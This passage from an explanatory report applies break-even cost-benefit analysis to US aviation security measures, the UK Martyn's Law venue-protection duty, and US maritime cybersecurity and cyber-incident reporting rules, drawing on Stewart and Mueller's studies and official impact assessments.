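or one successful attack every four years. That is still a demanding threshold, but it is far below "more than two attacks a year". For barriers, R = 0.75 and λ* is about one successful attack every 2,800 years.

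The ranking of the three measures is more certain than whether any one of them is worth its cost. All three address the same attack, so the frequency of attacks (λ) and the loss from each (L) cancel out of the comparison. Barriers cost $2.7 million a year for each 1% of attempts they stop, armed pilots about $13 million and marshals about $1.8 billion. An official can therefore conclude that barriers should come first without estimating λ or L.

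This depends on the estimated stopping rates, which Stewart and Mueller call uncertain and subjective, and partly on the assumption that the layers fail independently. A skilled team that evades intelligence officers may also be good at evading the checkpoint, so multiplying the layers' failure rates together would overstate their combined strength. At the extreme, all 11 pre-boarding layers would catch the same incompetent 10%, and 90% of attempts would get on board. Marshals would then stop about 1.9% of attempts and break even at 1.3 attempts a year, so they would still look expensive.

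Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, defend treating security layers as independent, arguing that one layer rarely affects how another performs. Sniffer dogs, for example, work the same whether or not a marshal is on the flight. This is reasonable, but it does not account for attackers whose skill helps them get past several layers.

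### Simulation and risk aversion

Single estimates don't show how uncertain the inputs are, so a companion paper, Stewart and Mueller's *Aviation Security, Risk Assessment, and Risk Aversion for Public Decisionmaking* (2013), uses ranges and a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this many times. The share of runs with a positive net benefit is the probability that the measure's benefits exceed its costs. For marshals, that probability reaches 90% only if at least 2.6 attacks a year are expected. Barriers have a better than 90% chance even at 0.06 attacks a year.

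These results assume a risk-neutral official, for whom a 1% chance of losing $50 billion is as bad as a certain loss of $500 million. Many people would pay more than $500 million to avoid that chance. Economists represent such preferences with a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. For a risk-averse person, the score falls faster as losses grow, so one loss of $50 billion is worse than 50 losses of $1 billion. The official chooses the option with the highest average score.

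In a simplified example, an official counts the marshals' cost at face value but treats a $50 billion attack as a $500 billion loss. The benefit rises tenfold, so the break-even rate falls from 2.4 attempts a year to 0.24. To justify marshals at 0.01 attempts a year, the official would have to treat the attack as a $12 trillion loss, 240 times its monetary value.

In the simulation, a risk-neutral official prefers barriers without marshals at every attack rate. A very risk-averse official has a 48% chance of preferring to keep the marshals, even at 0.01 attacks a year. Risk aversion can therefore change the choice, but Stewart and Mueller say that few, if any, government agencies are that risk-averse.

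Stewart, Ellingwood and Mueller (2011), in *Homeland security*, adjust the utility function until an official would be indifferent between spending an extra $75 billion a year on US security and not spending it. Anyone more risk-averse than that would favour the spending. They describe the aversion required as considerable.

Stewart and Mueller favour risk neutrality for governments, as OMB guidance does, because a government can absorb losses that would ruin a person or a firm. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, Mueller and Stewart accept that terrorism causes unusual fear but argue that people die when officials let emotion overwhelm analysis. Public fear can also reduce travel and trade, and an analyst can include these losses in L without changing the utility function. The $50 billion figure already includes some of them.

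Stewart and Mueller's 2018 paper uses a simpler allowance for modest risk aversion. Britain's Health and Safety Executive tells employers to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and it often accepts costs of up to three times the benefits. Stewart and Mueller apply the same factor to measures against bombs that passengers carry on board, assuming one undeterred attempt about every seven years and a loss of $25 billion. Police and FBI work returns 69 cents in benefits per dollar spent and bomb-sniffing dogs return 44 cents, so both pass only because of the allowance. Air marshals return 2 cents and fail.

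Checkpoint screening also fails to break even, returning 15 cents in benefits per dollar spent. Stewart and Mueller estimate its benefits by removing the checkpoint from their model and calculating how many more attacks would succeed if the number of attempts stayed the same. But many more people might attempt an attack if there were no checkpoint. To allow for this, Stewart and Mueller attribute half of the checkpoint's cost to deterrence and exclude that half from the calculation, but they do not test whether the deterrence is worth that much. The 15-cent estimate therefore can't show that airports should stop screening passengers, though it is better evidence for cheaper screening, which they also recommend.

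### Airport terminals

Some measures to protect airport terminals come much closer to the break-even point. Stewart and Mueller (2014), in *Cost-benefit analysis of airport security*, examine ten measures for the public areas of a large airport, using costs from a RAND study of Los Angeles International Airport. They consider four kinds of attack, which they treat as equally likely: a truck bomb, a car bomb, a bomb in luggage or a vest, and a shooting. Average losses from a successful attack range from $2 billion for a shooting to $10 billion for a truck bomb, though many bombs would fail to go off or would do little damage.

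Estimating risk reduction required converting the RAND study's words into numbers, based on research into what people mean by such phrases. "Very effective", for instance, became 80% to 90%. The resulting thresholds are attacks per airport per year, expressed as a percentage.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Threshold for a 50% chance of paying | Threshold for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast walls and shatterproof glass | $3.5 million | 0.22% | 0.43% |
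| More check-in and screening staff | $5 million | 0.25% | 0.42% |
| Better-trained armed police | $2.5 million | 0.35% | 1.1% |
| Closing the traffic lane nearest the terminal | $2.5 million | 0.53% | 1.2% |
| Searching vehicles for bombs | $14 million | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Searching all luggage at the entrance | $22 million | 7% | 20% |

Between 1998 and 2011, attackers struck large airports at a rate of about 0.5% per airport per year in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and 0.2% in the United States. At the higher rate, the first three measures have a better than even chance of being cost-effective. At the US rate, only the blast walls come close. Stewart and Mueller conclude that most extra protection for terminals isn't worth its cost, and that airports might relax some existing measures. But the US rate comes from a single attack, a shooting in Los Angeles in 2002. One more attack would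 have doubled the rate, giving both blast walls and extra staff a better than even chance of being cost-effective.

Effects on passengers matter more than the attack rate. If extra staff saved each departing passenger in Los Angeles five minutes, the time saved and the added airline revenue would be worth about $150 million a year, compared with a cost of $5 million, so the measure would be worthwhile even without any attacks. If closing the nearest lane delayed each passenger by five minutes, the yearly cost of the closure would rise from $2.5 million to about $105 million, and it would break even only if the airport were attacked every two years. CBP's estimate of shorter border queues similarly affected the case for the document rule.

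### The increase in homeland security spending

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, apply the same method to the whole increase in US homeland security spending after 2001. They estimate the increase at $75 billion a year by 2009, made up of $50 billion in federal spending, $15 billion in intelligence and $10 billion in state and local spending. The total excludes private security costs, airport delays and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

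They assume that older measures and a more watchful public had already removed half of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45% of the original risk. The break-even number of attacks that would succeed with neither the old nor the new measures in place is $75 billion / (0.45 × L). The last column shows the 45% of these attacks that the new spending would stop.

| Loss per attack | Comparable event | Break-even attacks a year | Attacks a year the new spending would stop |
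|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The failed Times Square car bomb of 2010, had it worked | 1,667 | 750 |
| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005 | 33 | 15 |
| $200 billion | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear device in central New York | 0.03 | 0.015 |

Mueller and Stewart say the new spending would have to foil all 1,667 small attacks, more than four a day. On their own assumption about effectiveness, it would foil 750, or about two a day. Even 750 is still far more than anything on record, and they consider $100 million a high estimate of the losses from such an attack.

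The result applies to the spending increase as a whole. Mueller and Stewart acknowledge that some of the money may have been well spent, and suggest that armoured cockpit doors were worth their cost. The calculation also considers attacks of one size at a time, but the spending would break even if the losses it prevented from attacks of all sizes totalled $75 billion a year.

### Worst cases and adaptive attackers

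Critics can object that even the most extreme case in the hijacking study assumes a loss of only $200 billion. Mueller and Stewart reply that officials who dwell on the worst case tend to forget how unlikely it is, a habit Sunstein calls probability neglect. They add that anyone worried about a nuclear bomb should spend money on preventing nuclear terrorism, not on general protection.

That answer works well for nuclear weapons, which air marshals do little to stop. It is less convincing for a hijacking that leads to a war. Mueller and Stewart suggest that an attack that set off a war like the one in Iraq could cost roughly as much as the nuclear attack, and recommend guarding against overreaction. An aviation official has no control over a future president's response, however, and if war is likely to follow, its cost belongs in the expected loss. At $5 trillion per attack, marshals would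 break even at about one attempt every 28 years. With barriers already in place, they would need one about every seven years. The higher loss could therefore justify marshals, but it would not move them ahead of barriers. (How to average over losses with no clear upper limit is a separate problem.)

Another published objection, from the risk analysts Cox and Brown, is that probabilities suit accidents better than intelligent attackers who adapt. Stewart and Mueller cite this work and reply that many terrorists are neither very intelligent nor very adaptive. They point to Michael Kenney's interviews with officials in Britain and Spain, who described militants who plan badly and often make mistakes. They also argue that targets are often so hard to predict that a defender might as well treat the choice as random.

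James Loy, a former deputy secretary of homeland security, argued in 2010 that terrorists had adapted to stronger cockpit doors by turning to shoe bombs. Mueller and Stewart answer that few aircraft had the new doors when the shoe bomber struck in late 2001, and that the doors were never a defence against bombs. This refutes Loy's example but does not rule out displacement in general.

The 2018 paper tests some forms of adaptation by attackers. In its model, existing layers stop 93% of bombing attempts. If an airport worker smuggles the bomb past the checkpoint, they stop 88%, and the attacker's chance of success rises from one in 15 to about one in nine. Stewart and Mueller think this shows that attackers cannot easily make large improvements to their chances. But an increase of more than half is substantial, and the analysts could model only plans they had thought of.

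### Deterrence leaves no record

The most difficult objection is that few attacks may mean that security is working. Officials can observe the attack rate only with the measure in place, so they never see λ, the rate without it. No database records a would-be hijacker who gives up after hearing about air marshals. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows on the political effect, which is that supporters of more security can say it worked if no attack follows and that the country needs more if one does.

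Deterrence could greatly strengthen the case for marshals. Without it, marshals remove 10% of the remaining risk and break even at one successful $50 billion attack every four years. Stewart and Mueller also try 25%, partly to allow for deterrence, which lengthens the interval to about ten years. If marshals deterred or stopped every hijacker who would otherwise succeed, they would remove all of the remaining risk (R = 1) and break even at one attack every 42 years, a rate some officials might find believable.

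Near-perfect deterrence is unlikely because marshals travel on so few flights. Stewart and Mueller even suggest that passengers might hesitate to tackle a hijacker if they expected a marshal to act. Marshals had made several dozen arrests by the time of the study, none related to terrorism. This record shows that marshals were not catching terrorists on board, but it is little evidence of how many they deterred.

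Mueller and Stewart assess security spending as a whole against the level of risk that regulators usually treat as unacceptable, one death a year per 100,000 people. They estimate that terrorism in the United States would reach that level without security measures only if the measures were preventing more than 3,000 deaths a year. They argue that the plots exposed since 2001 would have killed far fewer people even if all of them had succeeded. This is good evidence about plots that the police interrupted, but weaker evidence about deterrence, because people who were deterred early may never have formed a plot.

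Attacks on unguarded targets provide a partial check on how many groups airport security deters. A group that gives up on aircraft can still bomb a train or a crowded street, so if security were deterring many capable groups, some of them should have attacked other targets. Mueller and Stewart cite counts of 200 to 300 deaths a year worldwide from attacks by Islamist extremists outside war zones in the years after 2001. Such a low toll suggests that few capable groups existed to deter. It is weaker evidence about groups that wanted to attack only airliners, since they could have given up without turning to another target.

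## The UK duty to protect venues from terrorism

Shops, concert halls and bars are easier to attack than airliners, and since the early 2000s British governments have relied on voluntary advice to protect such places. The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 adds a legal duty. It is widely known as Martyn's Law, after Martyn Hett, one of the 22 people killed when a suicide bomber attacked a concert at Manchester Arena in May 2017.

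The Act became law on 3 April 2025 and makes the Security Industry Authority the regulator, according to Parallel Parliament's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2024-26*. Ministers promised venues at least 24 months to prepare, so the duties should not begin before April 2027.

### Who has to do what

The law covers places the public visits, such as shops, hotels, pubs, sports grounds and hospitals, and divides them by capacity. The Home Office's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill* (2024), the second of two impact assessments, estimates that the law covers 178,900 premises.

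About 154,600 of these premises are in the standard tier, which covers those that hold 200 to 799 people. Their operators must have procedures for an attack, such as evacuating people or locking the doors, and must make sure staff know them. Operators do not have to buy equipment.

The enhanced tier covers about 24,300 premises and events that hold 800 or more people. Their operators must also assess how an attack might happen and take measures against it, which could include bag searches, cameras, guards or vehicle barriers. Under the UK Parliament's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill*, an event counts if organisers can reasonably expect at least 800 people to be there at the same time and staff check tickets or other conditions of entry. Schools and places of worship stay in the standard tier whatever their size.

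Operators in both tiers have to do only what is "reasonably practicable", the gross disproportion test that British employers have faced in workplace safety cases since 1949.

### Two estimates of the cost

The first assessment, the Home Office's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill* (2023), accompanied a draft of the law. It gave a net present social value of minus £2,172 million. This is the monetised benefits over ten years minus the monetised costs, discounted at 3.5% a year. The yearly cost to business was £242 million. In 2024 the figures were minus £1,814 million and £207.5 million, which looks like a fall of about 15%.

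The fall was about 40% in real terms. The headline figures are not directly comparable because the 2023 figures are in 2019 prices and the 2024 figures are in 2024 prices. The table gives both sets of figures.

| | 2023 assessment | 2024 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest capacity covered | 100 | 200 |
| Premises in the standard tier | 279,000 | 154,600 |
| Net present social value, 2019 prices | −£2,172 million | −£1,273 million |
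| Yearly cost to business, 2019 prices | £242.0 million | £145.5 million |
| Price level used in the rows below | 2022 | 2024 |
| Net present social value | −£2,725 million | −£1,814 million |
| Yearly cost to business | £303.7 million | £207.5 million |
| Ten-year cost per standard premises | £2,160 | £3,313 |
| Ten-year cost per enhanced premises | £82,325 | £52,093 |
| Value of a death avoided | £2.7 million | £3.0 million |
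| Value of an injury avoided | £12,800 | £14,500 |

Ministers raised the threshold from 100 people to 200 between the two assessments. Law & Religion UK's *The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill* (2024) quotes their statement that this gave the duty a more appropriate scope. The change removed about 45% of standard-tier premises, but the tier's total cost fell by only about 15% because officials now expected each remaining venue to spend more on briefing staff.

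A larger saving came from correcting a mistake and required no change to the law. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), the independent body that checks the evidence in UK impact assessments, explains the mistake in *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill* (2024). Officials had asked venues how long a terrorism risk assessment takes and had read answers given in hours as working days. The correction cut the estimated time for a venue's first assessment from 368 staff hours to 30, and the continuing cost of risk assessments from £649 million to £59 million.

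The corrected figure is still uncertain. It relies on a survey of 287 people responsible for security, which the Home Office does not consider representative. When officials varied all the main assumptions together, the yearly cost to business ranged from £65.5 million to £566 million.

### Why the net value is negative

The 2024 assessment estimates costs of £1,834.5 million over ten years and monetised benefits of £20.4 million, all from a reduction in ordinary crime. To estimate the reduction in burglary, officials started with 7,573 burglaries a year at enhanced-tier premises. They assumed that 6% of the premises would hire guards and that the guards would cut burglary there by 26%. That would prevent about 118 burglaries a year, worth roughly £1.1 million.

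The Home Office counts the benefit from reducing terrorism as zero. It says it could not monetise this benefit because nobody has evidence on how well the measures work or can predict future attacks. The net figure would therefore be minus £1,814 million even if the law were certain to prevent every attack. The scenarios vary the costs and leave out the main benefit, so the result stays highly negative in all of them, as officials note.

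For the law to break even, its unmonetised benefits would have to be worth roughly the size of this negative figure, about £211 million a year or £3 for each UK resident. A break-even analysis starts from that amount. The negative figure does not show that the law costs more than it is worth, because it leaves out those benefits.

The Home Office used a different method to conclude that the law is value for money. It accepted that expected benefits of all kinds must exceed costs, then compared the law with doing nothing and found that only the law met the government's four objectives. One of those objectives was to make clear who is responsible for security at a venue, which a legal duty achieves almost by definition. Meeting that objective does not show whether the benefits reach £211 million a year.

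### How many deaths the law would have to prevent

Neither assessment gives a break-even figure in its discussion of benefits or value for money, but both contain the numbers needed to calculate one. The results below are calculated from those numbers and are not official estimates.

Both assessments value a death from terrorism by starting from the Home Office's estimate of the cost of a homicide and removing items such as police time. The result is £3.0 million in 2024 prices, which officials call a minimum. If avoided deaths were the only benefit, the law would break even at

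£207.5 million / £3.0 million = 69 deaths avoided a year.

The break-even number is about 112 a year on the 2023 figures (£303.7 million / £2.7 million). It ranges from 22 to 189 across the full range of 2024 cost estimates.

These numbers are far above the recorded toll. The Home Office counts 99 deaths in 24 attacks between 2005 and July 2023, or about 5.3 a year. It values all 99 at £299.6 million, which is less than a fifth of the law's ten-year cost. The 2023 assessment similarly valued 47 deaths from 2011 to 2021 at £126.7 million.

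Preventing injuries adds little to the law's benefits at the official value of £14,500 each. The law would have to prevent more than 14,000 injuries a year to break even on injuries alone. That value is based on ordinary violent crime, and the Home Office accepts that bomb injuries are worse. It is about 0.5% of the value of a death, whereas LaTourrette and Willis's quality-of-life method put even a moderate injury at 11%.

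The result depends mainly on which losses from an attack the analyst includes. Officials estimate that the five attacks of 2017 had direct costs of £196.4 million, an average of £39 million each, including casualties, property damage and the emergency response. The 2023 assessment also cited a RAND Europe estimate that terrorism cost the UK £43.7 billion, directly and indirectly, between 2004 and 2016. The table shows the critical risk reduction, R*, for each definition of the loss, using the 2024 cost of £207.5 million.

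| What the loss includes | Baseline expected loss a year | R* |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths only, at the 2005–2023 rate | £16 million | 1,300% |
| Direct costs, for 15 attacks since March 2017 at the 2017 average | £80 million | 260% |
| Direct and indirect costs, from RAND Europe | £3.4 billion | 6% |

The first two results mean that the law could never pay for itself, and the third means that it might do so quite easily. Even a reader who accepts the RAND Europe figure has reason to be cautious about the 6%. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Martyn's Law* (2023) asked the Home Office to comment on how robust the estimate was and to clarify whether it was a yearly figure or a total. The estimate also covers all terrorism in the UK, but only seven of the 15 attacks targeted venues that the law might cover. If those venues accounted for the same share of the losses, the law would have to remove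 about 13% of the risk there to break even.

The indirect losses include the effects of public fear, and the Home Office argues that visible precautions would reassure people. The Regulatory Policy Committee replied that asking thousands of small venues to raise awareness of terrorism could also make people more anxious. Neither cited a measurement showing which effect would be larger.

### Tiers, measures and individual venues

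The standard tier costs about £60 million a year and would have to prevent 20 deaths a year to break even on deaths alone. The enhanced tier costs about £147 million and would have to prevent 49. The 2024 assessment formally compares only two options, the whole law and no law, so it does not show whether applying the duty to large venues alone would be better.

Costs also vary greatly between measures. The 2023 assessment lists what venues said they would install or improve, and the Regulatory Policy Committee notes that the estimated cost of these measures did not change in 2024. The last column below divides the first-year cost by £2.7 million.

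| Measure | First-year cost | Deaths avoided to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| Security guards | £120.5 million | 45 |
| Vehicle barriers | £108.2 million | 40 |
| Security control rooms | £19.8 million | 7 |
| Panic buttons | £4.9 million | 2 |
| Trauma first aid kits | £1.6 million | Fewer than 1 |

Guards and barriers account for more than four-fifths of first-year spending on measures. First aid kits would repay their initial cost if they saved one life anywhere in the country before they needed replacing. As with cockpit barriers and air marshals, a cheap measure could be worthwhile even if the whole package is not.

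The "reasonably practicable" test could let operators make a similar distinction. An average enhanced-tier venue would spend about £6,000 a year. If all seven attacks on venues that might be covered had struck enhanced-tier premises, the chance of an attack at any one of them would be about one in 25,000 a year. At £39 million an attack, the expected direct loss would be about £1,500 a year. Even a threefold allowance for gross disproportion, which Stewart and Mueller took from British safety practice, would justify spending only about £4,600 a year.

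Expected losses vary widely around the average, however. About two-thirds of the enhanced tier consists of shops, restaurants and similar businesses, and only 268 premises are stadiums or arenas. One attack on an arena in just over seven years implies an expected loss of about £20,000 a year at each of the 268. A rate based on a single attack is very uncertain, but it suggests that the same measure could be reasonable at an arena and excessive at a large furniture shop.

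The Home Office expects the regulator to consider a business's ability to pay, and says that some smaller businesses may not have to install anything. Installing nothing would cut their costs by about 90% but also reduce the protection they provide, so the law's total cost and effect depend on how the regulator takes ability to pay into account.

### Attacks and disrupted plots

The 2024 assessment reports 15 terrorist attacks and 39 disrupted late-stage plots in the UK since March 2017, excluding terrorism related to Northern Ireland. The 2023 version refers to "several" attacks and 37 plots. In both, the Home Office uses these numbers to show that the threat is real and continuing, but does not calculate an incident rate from them or use them to estimate the law's benefits.

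Fifteen attacks between March 2017 and July 2024 is about two a year. Adding the 39 plots raises the rate to 7.4 a year. At £39 million each, the baseline expected loss rises from £80 million to £290 million, and R* falls from 260%, which is impossible, to about 70%, which is still very demanding.

That calculation gives the plots too much weight, because λ counts only attacks that other defences would not stop. Police and intelligence officers stopped the 39 plots before the law existed and would presumably stop similar plots without it, so stopping them should not be counted as a benefit of venues' evacuation plans.

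Disrupted plots show how much the attack rate depends on the police. Of the 54 known attacks and plots, the police stopped 72%. If they had stopped only 60%, the country would have had about three attacks a year instead of two, and R* would have been about a third lower. An official who expects plots to become harder to detect therefore has a reason to use a higher λ than the past attack rate. The Home Office does expect this, because people who radicalise quickly and act alone with simple weapons give the police little warning.

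The attacks that get through may also be smaller on average than the ones that police stop, because an ambitious plot takes more people and preparation, which gives officers more chances to discover it. However, some of the 39 plots would have failed anyway, and the assessments do not include the number that targeted venues.

The average since 2017 may also overstate the current rate of late-stage plots, because 2017 was an unusually violent year. If both assessments used up-to-date counts, officers disrupted only two more such plots between May 2023 and July 2024, after averaging about six a year before that.

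### Why the committee changed its rating

The Regulatory Policy Committee gave the first assessment a red rating in March 2023, meaning it was not fit for purpose, and rated the second fit for purpose in August 2024. The change is very little evidence about whether the law would work, because the rating covers only the estimate of direct costs to business and the assessment of effects on small firms.

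The cost estimate had already passed in 2023, after the Home Office corrected an earlier draft. That draft spread the costs over 12 years, including two with no costs, left out outdoor festivals, and treated lower crime as a direct benefit to business. The corrections raised the estimated yearly cost from £199.6 million to £242 million. The red rating was for the small-firm assessment, which did not adequately explain why small businesses could not be exempt or how officials would limit the burden on them. The 2024 version covered both points in much more detail.

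The committee hardly changed its view of the measures' effectiveness. It rated the cost-benefit analysis "weak" both times and found no evidence that the measures would reduce terrorism, particularly the limited steps that small venues would have to take. It also asked the Home Office to say more about displacement, since attackers might move to less defended places such as public streets.

Displacement is a more serious problem for the enhanced tier than for the standard tier. Guards and barriers may send an attacker elsewhere, though the Home Office counts a move to a less crowded place as a benefit. Evacuation procedures, as in Lakdawalla's example, do not displace attacks. For the standard tier, evidence is missing on how many people would survive an attack because staff knew what to do.

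As evidence, the Home Office credits vehicle barriers around Parliament with ending an attack in 2018, and cites research that people respond better if they hear about the threat before a crisis. The attack is a single case at one of the most heavily protected sites in the country, and the research does not give a number of lives saved.

Officials plan to review the law within four years of its start. At about one attack a year on venues it might cover, they would have around four attacks to study, probably too few to detect even a one-third cut in deaths. They could more easily test whether staff know their procedures and how quickly they can clear or lock a building. Analysts could then combine those results with models of past attacks to estimate R roughly.

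### Supporters and venue operators

Supporters rely more on the findings of official inquiries than on a calculation. The Manchester Arena Inquiry called the voluntary system inadequate and recommended a legal duty. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and the coroner at the London Bridge inquests had also raised the lack of clear legal responsibilities. Parallel Parliament's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill* (2024) records that the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, said the Bill had the prime minister's wholehearted support when she introduced its main debate in October 2024.

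The economic case for a duty is that venues have too little reason to act without one. Much of the harm from an attack falls on visitors and the wider economy, and the government knows more about the threat than venue operators do. Research for the Home Office in 2019 found that businesses gave terrorism a much lower priority than fire or workplace safety, and were unlikely to prepare for it unless the law required them to. Staff are also usually on the scene before the emergency services. Voluntary advice may therefore lead to too little protection, but it does not follow that this set of measures is worth its cost.

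In the first public consultation, in 2021, more than 70% of respondents agreed that venues should take proportionate measures to protect the public. Support was weaker in 2024, when the Home Office asked specifically about the standard tier, which then started at 100 people. Of 1,981 respondents, 48% agreed that these premises should be legally required to prepare. Among respondents from premises holding 100 to 299 people, 39% agreed, 51% expected the requirements to be difficult, and 58% were at least somewhat worried that the cost would affect their ability to stay open. About three in ten respondents from places of worship and a third from village halls and community centres supported the duty. People who chose to respond may have had stronger views than other operators.

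The higher threshold partly addressed this objection, since 72% of the village halls and community centres that responded held fewer than 200 people and would now be exempt. The financial worries are also hard to reconcile with the estimated cost of about £110 a year for a very small business in the standard tier. But many of these venues depend on volunteers, and respondents feared that extra paperwork and responsibility would discourage people from helping. The Regulatory Policy Committee thought the Home Office should have examined that risk.

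Larger venues face higher costs. An enhanced-tier business with fewer than ten staff would pay about £4,900 a year, or 1.1% of average turnover for a firm of that size. At a turnover of £85,000 the share would be nearly 6%, although officials doubt that many venues that hold 800 people earn so little. They expect most operators to pass the cost on to customers, which would add less than £1 a visit at any venue with more than 4,900 visitors a year.

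The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, in *IRTL Note on draft Terrorism Protection of Premises Bill* (2023), found the overall purpose of the draft unclear. The purpose affects what evidence analysts need to judge the law. If the aim is to prevent attacks, they need to know how often attackers would give up or go elsewhere. If it is to save lives once an attack has begun, they need evidence on how people escape and how quickly the injured receive treatment. Drills and records of past attacks can supply some of this evidence.

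## Cybersecurity rules for US ports and critical infrastructure

Analysts of terrorism rules have few attacks to count, but police, insurers and government agencies have recorded thousands of cyberattacks. Most cost the victim fairly little, though a few have halted a shipping line or a fuel pipeline for days. Analysts can therefore estimate the rate of ordinary incidents from these records, but they know little about how often the very costly ones will happen or how many of them a rule would prevent.

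US officials estimated the costs of two recent cybersecurity rules but put no money value on the benefits. One rule makes ship and port operators protect their computer systems. The other, which is not yet in force, would make companies in many industries report cyberattacks to the government.

### Minimum standards for ships and ports

The Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) applies to US-flagged ships, port facilities and offshore platforms that already need a security plan under a 2002 law. Each operator must appoint a cybersecurity officer, write a cybersecurity plan for the agency to approve, and hold two drills a year. Every five years it must arrange a penetration test, in which testers try to break into its systems. Other requirements cover passwords, encryption and software updates.

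The rule took effect on 16 July 2025. It will cost $1.25 billion over ten years, or $138.7 million a year at a 2% discount rate, according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security, United States Coast Guard* (2025). The Coast Guard expects the benefits to be "significant but currently unquantifiable".

Officials describe past attacks that the rule might have stopped, rather than estimating its benefits. Their main maritime example is NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and crippled companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk. It looked like ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, but it did more damage.

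Maersk's IT staff warned in 2016 about outdated operating systems, poor patching (installing software fixes) and a network with no internal barriers. The company planned improvements but had not made them before the attack, which cost it nearly $300 million. It restored its data after two weeks, partly through luck, because a power cut in Ghana had already disconnected the server that held the only clean copy of data Maersk needed to rebuild its network.

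The Coast Guard argues that patching "would likely prevent" a similar attack, and that internal barriers would have limited the damage. It does not work out how many such attacks the rule would have to prevent, but the calculation is simple:

C/L = $138.7 million / $300 million = 0.46 a year.

The rule would break even if it fully prevented one loss the size of Maersk's about every 26 months. If it removed only half of the risk, such attacks would have to happen 0.92 times a year without the rule for it to break even. If it removed a fifth, they would have to happen 2.3 times a year.

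The available count of attacks is not enough to show whether that is realistic. Officials cite a study by Meland and colleagues, who found 46 successful cyberattacks that significantly affected the maritime industry worldwide between 2010 and 2020, or about 4.2 a year. If every one had cost $300 million and had hit an operator under the US rule, the baseline expected loss would be about $1.26 billion a year and R* would be 11%. If only a tenth of that loss fell on operators under the rule, R* would be 110%, which no rule could achieve. Meland and colleagues also thought it highly unlikely that they had found every incident, so the true rate may be higher.

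### Why the Maersk comparison is loose

The rule covers US-flagged ships and facilities under US maritime security law, but Maersk operates globally. Some of Maersk's $300 million loss arose at offices and terminals outside the United States, which better security at an American port would not necessarily have protected. Counting the whole loss as a benefit of the rule makes the rule look easier to justify than it is.

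The $300 million also covers only Maersk's own loss, not the losses to others when trucks queued at ports and businesses did not receive their goods. The Coast Guard says it can't estimate these losses because they depend on the type and length of an attack and on how people respond. If others had lost twice as much as Maersk did, the total would have been $900 million, and the rule would need to prevent only one such attack every six and a half years to break even.

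No set of minimum standards will stop every attack. Officials themselves quote a 2018 report by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which warned that even large firms with substantial resources may be helpless against sophisticated attacks by foreign states. Many operators had also adopted some of the measures before the rule. About two-thirds of facility owners were already doing penetration tests, so that requirement adds little protection for them, and R should include only the protection the rule adds.

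Break-even figures are more useful for comparing versions of the rule. Penetration testing every five years costs $11.2 million a year, so it would pay for itself if it prevented one $300 million loss about every 27 years. The Coast Guard also considered annual tests, which would cost $54.7 million a year, and rejected them as too expensive. To justify the additional $43.5 million a year, annual tests would have to prevent a further loss of that size about every seven years. Officials would need to know how many more flaws annual testing would find to choose between the two, but they did not estimate this.

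### A duty to report cyber incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write rules for reporting serious cyberattacks on companies in areas such as energy, health care and finance. The proposed rules would give companies 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment (CISA, 2024).

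The agency estimated that the duty would cover 316,244 organisations, which would send about 15,800 incident reports a year. It estimated the annualised cost at $244.6 million, with a range of $225.4 million to $415.4 million.

Over the whole period, industry would spend about $1.06 billion working out whether the rule applied and what it required, $306 million keeping records, and only $79 million filling in reports. About $432 million would fall on nearly 13 million organisations that only had to establish that the rule did not apply to them. The government would spend another $1.18 billion, mainly on staff and technology to receive and analyse the reports.

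The notice includes a section on break-even analysis but gives no result. CISA says the department has usually compared a rule's cost with the losses from a terrorist attack or another extremely rare event, whereas this rule concerns much more common incidents. CISA quotes Sunstein on conditional justification and asks the public for the missing inputs: how many substantial incidents occur each year, what they cost, and how much early warning would help.

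It also lists several possible values for the loss per incident. Most come from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that analysed 1,893 incidents with known losses between 2012 and 2021. The table uses these values to calculate the break-even results that the notice leaves out, with the expected 15,812 reports a year as the number of incidents.

| Loss per incident | What it measures | Incidents to prevent each year | Share of all incidents (R*) | Implied yearly loss from all incidents |
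|---|---|---|---|---|
| $266,000 | Typical loss (geometric mean) | 920 | 5.8% | $4.2 billion |
| $25 million | Ordinary average | 10 | 0.06% | $395 billion |
| $52 million | Loss exceeded by one incident in 20 | 5 | 0.03% | $822 billion |
| $82 million | Median business interruption, from another Cyentia study | 3 | 0.02% | $1.3 trillion |

The final column shows that the last three rows imply implausibly high losses, so they are weak evidence that the rule is almost certain to pay for itself. Victims reported $10.3 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2022, according to figures that the Coast Guard cites. Many losses go unreported, but it is hard to believe that the true total for these organisations alone was nearly 40 times as high. Incidents with a known loss are probably larger than average, and CISA expects most of the organisations covered to be small businesses, so an average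 from the Cyentia data can't simply be applied to all 15,812 incidents.

The first row is more believable, but it has the opposite weakness. A geometric mean gives little weight to extreme losses, so multiplying it by the number of incidents leaves out much of the damage that the largest ones cause. That would make the true R* lower than 5.8%. On the other hand, a typical small business may lose less than $266,000, which would make it higher. (The gap between $266,000 and $25 million is a sign of heavy-tailed losses.)

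### Objections and delays

Companies objected that the proposal would cover too many of them, overlap with other federal reporting duties and collect sensitive information from victims. They also warned that it would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* reports that many commenters asked for a smaller scope and clearer definitions.

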